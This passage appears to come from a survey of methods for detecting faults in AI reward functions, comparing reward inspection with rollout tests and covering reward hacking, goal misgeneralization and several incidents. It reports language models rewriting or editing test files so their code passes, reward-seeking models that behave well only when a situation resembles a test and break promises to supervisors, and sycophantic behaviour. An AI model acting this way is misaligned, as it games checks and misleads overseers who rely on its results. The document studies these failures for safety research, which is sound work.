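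The theorem also shows only that test scores can be uninformative, by giving four starting policies for which they are. It doesn't establish how often real starting policies are like this, or rule out every check before training. If the test set consists of the starting policy's own answers and the developer knows β, reweighting those answers by exp(r/β) estimates each outcome. Luo and colleagues' check on the drawer-opening robot uses the same principle. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that the estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the sample rarely contains.

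The choice of test set can even change the correction, because developers use the test set to estimate how much to subtract. In one of the paper's simulations, where the reward also contains a term for the square of length, shifting the test set's average length changes the estimated weight on length from 1.0 to −1.4. Subtracting a negative weight rewards length, which in that example happens to increase the true reward, while the correction estimated on the original test set lowers it.

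### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with a Skywork reward model and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran reinforcement learning with four random seeds for each of three penalties, λ = 0, 4 and 8. The table compares the averages without a penalty and with the largest one:

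| Measure | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence between correct and incorrect answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened answers as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose while its accuracy on trivia questions fell, and its confidence predicted less accurately which answers were right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage. The penalty caused the change, since training without it left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels.

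*Reward Bias Substitution* offers a plausible explanation for the fall in accuracy, that penalizing length discourages hedging. The experiment does not establish this, and it covers only one small model and one reward model. A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. In 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter on average. But sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

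The researchers also rechecked a published length correction on five reward models. Across all answers to a set of prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models penalized length after the correction, three of them more strongly than they had favored or penalized it before. On a set of math problems, the correction lowered the accuracy of the selected answers by 3.6 percentage points for one reward model. The probe-based correction by Fein and colleagues did better, improving the true measure for four of the five reward models.

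A second theorem in the paper shows that two measurements on answers from policies optimized on the original and corrected rewards are enough to tell the outcomes apart: the change in true reward and the change in each irrelevant feature. This follows almost directly from how the paper defines the outcomes, but it is useful in practice because it shows what to measure. The paper recommends using best-of-N selection or a short training run with at least two unrelated starting policies, and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. It surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported everything needed to confirm a success. The test covers only the features on the list, and it requires someone who can judge true quality.

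### A biased policy under an unbiased reward

A policy can also become more biased even when the reward does not have that bias. *Alignment Tampering* took the four outside reward models that had passed its matched-pair test for a preference for the word "AI" and used them to select the best of up to 16 answers from a specially trained language model. The share of selected answers containing "AI" rose with the number of candidates.

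They had trained that language model to write two kinds of answers to prompts containing the phrase "can you". One kind was accurate, safe and full of mentions of AI, while the other was unhelpful or harmful and did not mention it. The reward models chose the first kind because it was better. The average scores from one of them, a Skywork model, show the size of the two effects:

| Answers compared | With "AI" | Without "AI" |
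|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs of similar quality | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| The specially trained model's own answers | −6.3 | −37.4 |

An answer containing the word loses about 4.5 points when quality is equal. Among the model's own answers, those with the word score 31 points higher because their better quality outweighs that penalty. The matched-pair test measured the reward correctly, but the bias came from the starting policy. People also preferred answers with the bias. When 20 participants picked the best and worst of four answers, the best contained the bias and the worst did not in 36% of cases, and the reverse happened in 1.3%.

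Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers trained other versions of the language model, whose biased answers were only slightly better than the rest or about equally good, and trained new reward models on comparisons of these versions' answers. When the biased answers were slightly better, selecting from 16 answers instead of one raised the share with the bias from 11% to 33%. When they were about equally good, the share did not rise. In the second, the researchers applied SARM, one of the four outside reward models, to ordinary language models without the built-in link between bias and quality. For one based on Qwen3-4B, going from 4 to 16 candidates lowered the share of answers mentioning AI from 15.6% to 13.4%. SARM therefore increased the bias with one starting policy and slightly reduced it with another, much as in the theorem.

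The researchers deliberately created this link between the bias and better answers, and say it remains open whether ordinary training produces it. Scoring the starting policy's answers would easily reveal the link, since those with the bias average −6.3 and all answers together average −31.4. But correcting the reward would not fix the problem, because even a perfect judge of quality would prefer the better answers, which tend to have the bias. The developer would have to change the policy or give it good answers without the bias to learn from.

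### When the policy pursues something else

In the cases so far, the policy at least moves toward higher reward. A policy may instead learn a rule that earned high reward in training but doesn't lead to it in new situations. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. An agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

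During training, running right and going to the coin both collect it every time, so the reward does not favor either one. If someone moves the coin to the left, an agent that learned to run right misses it. An inspector would find nothing wrong with the reward, which is correctly given for collecting the coin wherever it is. Its EPIC distance from the true reward is zero, but a small distance gives a guarantee only for optimal policies, and this agent's policy is no longer optimal once the coin moves.

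This weakens Michaud and colleagues' case for inspecting a reward to learn a capable agent's goal. Knowing that the airport is the intended destination helps the visitor in their example only if the friend is actually driving there.

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research, studied another possibility, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model adjusts its behavior to whatever it has learned about what earns reward from its grader, the reward model or program that scores it. In one test, a user asked an OpenAI model still in training for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

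To measure this tendency, the researchers train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages. For one copy, the documents state that graders reward a certain way of writing code, while another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The "grader gap" is

(how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy does).

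If the first copy uses the style in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. Comparing the grader with another authority matters because a model might adopt the style just because it has read about it so often, or because it assumes users want it too.

The researchers applied this to several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended much more on the documents than the early version's. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether the documents described graders as rewarding honesty or completion at any cost.

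No one can check the measurement against the true motives of a real model, so the researchers tested it on models whose tendencies they knew. They used it to correctly identify which authority three specially trained models favored on short programming tasks. The gap was 86 points for an open model that another group had trained to exploit its rewards, compared with 33 for the original model.

The two copies in each comparison started from the same model with the same history of rewards, but they behaved differently because the documents described different graders. Inspecting the real reward model would not reveal this difference, because inspection shows what the grader rewards, not what the policy has learned about it. Højmark and colleagues add that even a perfect grader would not settle how such a model behaves where nobody is grading. This is also hard to learn from rollout tests, because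 a reward-seeking model may behave well only while the situation resembles a test.

### Whether to fix a fault that the policy ignores

People who favor inspection can reasonably reply to much of this that a fault in the reward is worth fixing even if the current policy doesn't exploit it, because developers reuse rewards. The theorem about starting policies supports this reply, since a reward that is harmless with one policy may do harm with the next. A harmless reward can also become harmful when the tasks or environment change, as with the planted bonus for blessings and the CoinFlipGoal reward. Reward-seeking strengthens the reply, because a policy that has learned what its grader rewards may look for faults that an ordinary policy would never find by chance.

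The reply does not help with the coin-collecting agent, whose reward has no fault to fix. Inspection also often finds more differences than developers have time to repair, so they need to estimate which ones a policy is likely to exploit.

A good reason to fix a fault doesn't show that a particular fix works. Subtracting points for length was an obvious remedy for a real fault, and the researchers discovered its drawback by testing the trained model.

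## Which check finds the fault first, and at what cost

Researchers testing the length penalty completed twelve training runs before they learned of its drawback. Inspecting the reward could reveal a fault sooner, because the fault is present as soon as developers finish fitting the reward. A rollout test reveals the fault only after the policy has learned to exploit it, and a weak policy may learn this slowly or not at all.

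### Faults that weak agents miss

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) showed in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that a reward can look fine with a small agent and fail with a larger one. They wrote nine faulty rewards for simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each reward, varying network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine rewards, larger agents earned less true reward. In four of these cases, the drop came suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behavior. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

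In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true goal is a short average journey, but the faulty reward measures average speed. Small agents merged and slowed the other cars slightly, while large agents stopped on the ramp and never merged. Suppose ten cars are on the highway, and all eleven would travel at 18 meters per second after a merge. If the eleventh car stops instead, the other ten keep going at 20, and the average is 200/11, or about 18.2, so the reward is slightly higher even though the people in the stopped car never arrive.

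Most of these shifts would have been hard to predict from recordings of small agents. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the faulty and true rewards in four settings, and it was negative only for the merging car. In the other three, it was high early in training and somewhat lower afterward. They also tried detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent, but every detector performed close to chance on at least one of five tasks.

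These rewards were short formulas, so a person could have read "average speed" and thought of the stopped car. But someone who objected to all nine formulas would have made four objections that the tests with larger networks did not confirm. One of those four formulas, the Riverraid reward, was still faulty because it penalized jerky flying too lightly. This did no harm as networks grew, but when the researchers trained an agent for longer, the agent's true reward rose and then fell. A rollout test that varied only the size of the agent would have missed this.

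Later evidence also indicates that capability matters. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable models exploit their rewards in more sophisticated ways. Training before reinforcement learning matters too. In *Countdown-Code*, a language model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle and can edit the test file used to determine its reward. Only two of eight ready-made models learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% cheated. Most of the six then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and two did so in more than 80% of rollouts at their peak. The loophole was there from the start, so a developer who had tested the reward with one of these six models before fine-tuning would have approved it.

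The models also found different loopholes. One that learned to cheat without examples changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. Another, fine-tuned on o4-mini's solutions, rewrote the test so that it always passed. Fixing only the loophole that one model found would have left the other open.

Developers may be able to find faults in a reward sooner by prompting the policy to look for them. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which uses about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit, Qwen models learned to exploit the reward very slowly unless they were explicitly prompted to look for exploits. Training with such a prompt could show which faults exist, but not how soon a policy would find them in ordinary training.

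### When to look, and what to measure

Looking at rollouts early in training can also mislead. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes programming models that could rewrite the tests for their own code. In roughly the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their solutions usually failed even the new versions. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, so someone who looked at step 20 would have thought the problem was going away. After that, they went back to rewriting tests, this time successfully. The pattern appeared in two models and with five random seeds.

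A fault can also grow quickly between checks. In the CHERRL experiments with planted bonuses, Wang and colleagues found that once exploitation began, the rewarded feature usually became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. The exception was a specific format, which the model could produce only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The choice of test matters just as much. On a benchmark for following instructions, a policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for one trained without any bonus. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where a language model compares answers, the policy with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5, so a developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have preferred the damaged policy. Wang and colleagues suspect that the exploits happen to produce answers that the judge model tends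 to rate highly.

The right measure can reveal a fault early. When Luo and colleagues trained the drawer-opening robot, wrong-drawer openings were already rising at the first checkpoint they evaluated, so counting them separately would have shown the problem well before training ended.

### How far to push a policy

The same reward can help a policy at first and harm it later, so the result of a rollout test depends on how far training goes. Gao and colleagues measured this with a large reward model standing in for the true reward. If d is the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true reward followed

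R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection, and

R = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The number α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly errors in the learned reward eat into it.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N. The true reward rises to a peak of 1 at d = 2, then falls back to 0 at d = 4. Tests at d = 1 and d = 3 both give 0.75, but further optimization would raise the true reward at d = 1 and lower it at d = 3. The developer has to measure the true reward at several points to tell these cases apart, because the learned reward keeps rising in both.

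This decline was much more predictable than the sudden shifts in the traffic simulation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. The larger policy they tested didn't overoptimize more than the smaller one. With 6 billion parameters, it peaked at almost the same divergence as the one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its learned and true scores was nearly the same. However, the researchers tested only two sizes, and an average over many kinds of prompts may hide sudden changes on a few of them.

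Drawing such a curve takes a great many true scores, which is why Gao and colleagues used a reward model instead of people. They found that more comparisons made the learned reward safer to optimize, but they could not find a simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

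σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards among answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula treats training as choosing the best answer from a list. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of which are relevant to one prompt, and the best of n normally distributed rewards is about σ√(2·log n) above the average. With 10,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the second term in the minimum is log 201, or about 5.3, and the data cannot support any further gain once the divergence exceeds that value. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons raises this limit only to about 9.9.

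Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and smaller models trained on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They advise letting the divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since going further risks overoptimization. Nobody can measure p directly, so the rule is more useful for estimating how the limit changes than for setting one. It also concerns the average reward, so a developer can't use it to predict which fault the policy will exploit.

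### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that spread through several models before anyone found its cause.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | After the release of GPT-5.1, users complain that the model is too familiar. OpenAI checks its verbal habits and finds that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT has risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. |
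| A few months later, after the release of GPT-5.4 | Staff and users notice a bigger increase. A new analysis leads to the reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of the styles that users could select. |
| Mid-March 2026 | OpenAI retires the Nerdy personality. |
| Testing of GPT-5.5 | Employees notice the same habit in the new model, whose training began before anyone had found the cause. OpenAI adds an instruction to the prompt to suppress it. |
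| April 29, 2026 | OpenAI publishes its account. |

The policy's behavior provided the first clue. In November the increase in mentions of "goblin" did not seem alarming, and because the word was harmless, nobody had a reason to search for a faulty reward. The second analysis found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it.

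Direct inspection then found the cause. With help from Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This is a share of datasets, not answers, and it doesn't show how much higher the scores were. The outputs also weren't true matched pairs, because an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful in other ways, and this reward was meant to encourage playfulness.

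OpenAI could have made the same comparison before GPT-5.1, since it needs only outputs and their scores, but it is unclear whether anyone would have thought to check for goblins. Suppose the audit covered 21 datasets and 16 of them (76.2%) favored the words. A word with no effect on the reward would do this well by chance about 1.3% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence for a word chosen in advance. But in a blind search through 50,000 words, about 670 would do as well by chance. The search would also turn up words that a nerdy personality ought to use. Ranking the words by the size of their effect would help, and so would using a language model to look for odd patterns, but somebody would still have to decide that "goblin" was a fault and "quantum" was not. Inspecting the reward could have found the preference without the hint from the policy, but the hint made the search far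 easier.

Inspecting the reward would not have revealed how far the habit would spread. OpenAI applied this reward only to prompts with the Nerdy personality, but mentions of the two words grew by nearly the same proportion on prompts without it. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because developers put some of the model's outputs into the data for later fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 was released without a Nerdy personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, and a search of its fine-tuning data found many examples containing them. OpenAI therefore had to filter the training data as well as remove the reward.

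### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In the goblin case, people noticed the habit but took months to trace it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o because its tests of the trained model had looked good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

- **Before release:** The update combines several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looks beneficial by itself. Standard evaluations look good, and the small group of users who try the model seem to like it. Some expert testers say that its behavior feels slightly off.
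- **April 24–25:** OpenAI releases the update to all users over two days.
- **April 27:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the behavior is unacceptable and changes the model's instructions that night.
- **April 28:** OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about a day.
- **May 2:** OpenAI publishes its explanation.

The developers had a finished policy and plenty of rollouts, but none of the evaluations before release measured sycophancy. The user test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used, so a model that had learned to please users would probably do well on it. Only the expert testers noticed anything wrong, and OpenAI gave more weight to the quantitative results.

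OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen even if nobody changes that signal. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while the reward from user ratings scores it 2 points higher. With a weight of 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on user ratings, the flattering answer's total is 0.4 points lower than the honest one's. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.2 points higher. Inspecting only the main reward would reveal nothing wrong, so the check has to use the weighted total that trains the policy.

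OpenAI does not say whether anyone inspected the new reward signal before training, alone or combined with the others. It says only that each change had looked beneficial by itself, which could refer to tests of trained models. So this case doesn't show whether inspection would have caught the fault. Testing the reward on matched pairs of flattering and honest answers would have taken little effort, and OpenAI could have thought of it before seeing the new policy, because it had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o. But OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment and says that users' saved memories sometimes made the problem worse, which no inspection of the reward would have revealed.

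### What each check costs

Inspecting a reward takes longer when the inspector wants more precision. Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons among five rewards in PointMass, a simple simulation where an agent moves along a line. A quick EPIC calculation took 17 seconds, and a more precise one took 6,738 seconds, almost two hours. They estimated that training policies on all five rewards with three random seeds each would take 14,745 seconds, about four hours. The quick calculation was therefore about 870 times faster than training, but the precise one was only about twice as fast.

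These times are for rewards the researchers wrote by hand as short formulas, and a large learned reward takes longer to compute. The quick calculation required about 17 million reward values and the precise one more than a billion, while one training run required a million. If a large reward model can score 1,000 transitions per second, the quick calculation would take almost five hours and the precise one more than twelve days. EPIC saves a lot of time when acting in the environment or updating the policy is the slow part, but much less when scoring transitions is the slow part.

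For the robot tasks, Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 rollouts of the starting policy to check a reward, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Their check saves training but not labeling, because a developer who trains first also has to label a few hundred rollouts to see what the policy learned. If a person needs 30 seconds to watch each rollout, labeling 120 takes an hour and labeling 512 takes a little over four.

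Training language models repeatedly takes a lot of computing time. The 325 runs that Deng and colleagues collected for SimHack took about 9,000 GPU-hours, even though the models had only 0.6 or 4 billion parameters. One run of the larger model took about 49 GPU-hours. The ten runs of the smaller model used to fit the simulator took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of the larger one. But the simulator also requires an estimate of how often the starting policy cheats on each problem. To get this, the researchers generated 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or about a million in all, while an average training run generated about 60,000. They do not say how much computing time this step took, though a developer has to do it only once for each starting policy.

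The table compares the main checks. The figures come from different tasks, so they show roughly how many resources each check needs but don't rank the checks exactly.

| Check | Training runs | Labels or reference | Computing time | Inspector's time | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | none | which answer in each pair should win | two scores per pair | thinking of a feature and checking the edits | the reward's scores |
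| EPIC distance | none | a trusted reference reward | 17 to 6,738 seconds for five hand-written formulas | choosing the coverage distribution | both rewards' scores and a set of transitions |
| Scoring the starting policy's rollouts | none | 120 to 512 outcome labels | 120 to 512 robot executions | naming the bad outcomes; one to four hours of video if no simulator can label them | the starting policy and the reward's scores |
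| SimHack | ten small runs | a program that detects each hack | about 133 GPU-hours, plus a million answers from the starting policy | defining what counts as a hack | records of every training step |
| Rollout test | at least one full run, better several | labels or human judgments of the final rollouts | 5,040 robot executions, or about 49 GPU-hours for a small language model | watching rollouts, then tracing the cause | the policy, the environment and the means to train |

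### When each check is the cheaper one

A rollout test adds little work for a developer who is going to train the policy anyway, because the only extra step is judging the results. Inspecting the reward first is then worthwhile if it prevents enough wasted runs. In the robot tasks, a check with 512 executions uses about a tenth as many as a training run, and one with 120 uses about a fortieth. Counting only executions, the larger check breaks even if it prevents one wasted run for every ten rewards checked, and the smaller one if it prevents one for every forty. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which can lead a developer to spend time repairing a reward that would have worked, and the harm from releasing a bad policy, which in the GPT-4o case fell on users.

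Matched pairs take the least work when developers already suspect a particular bias, such as sycophancy or a preference for long answers. Developers can test hundreds of candidate rewards this way in the time it takes to train one policy. When nobody knows what to look for, matched pairs take more work, most of it spent finding a feature to test. EPIC is a good choice for a benchmark, where the creators build a reference reward once and many researchers use it. For a new task without a reference reward, a developer would first have to build one, which could easily take more work than training a policy.

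Scoring the starting policy's rollouts usually takes less work than training if the bad outcome is easy to recognize and appears within a few hundred rollouts. This advantage disappears for rarer faults. A developer would need about 30,000 rollouts, six times as many as a robot training run uses, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example of a fault that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts.

SimHack makes sense for comparing many training plans on the same problems. Not counting the million answers from the starting policy, its ten small runs take no more compute than one real run of each of three plans. One real run per plan is rarely enough because the onset of hacking varies so much between runs, and five runs of a single plan take about 245 GPU-hours.

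Training a policy is quickest in small simulators. One run in PointMass takes about 16 minutes. At that scale, training a policy on the learned reward would probably take less time than studying the reward network, and the developer doesn't have to guess the fault beforehand. Training a policy can also be the better choice for a large model if the developer will use the reward only once, with a single policy, and can accept having to throw that policy away. If other policies will use the same reward, each needs its own rollout test, while the developer can keep a set of matched pairs and rerun it with very little compute or effort whenever the reward changes.
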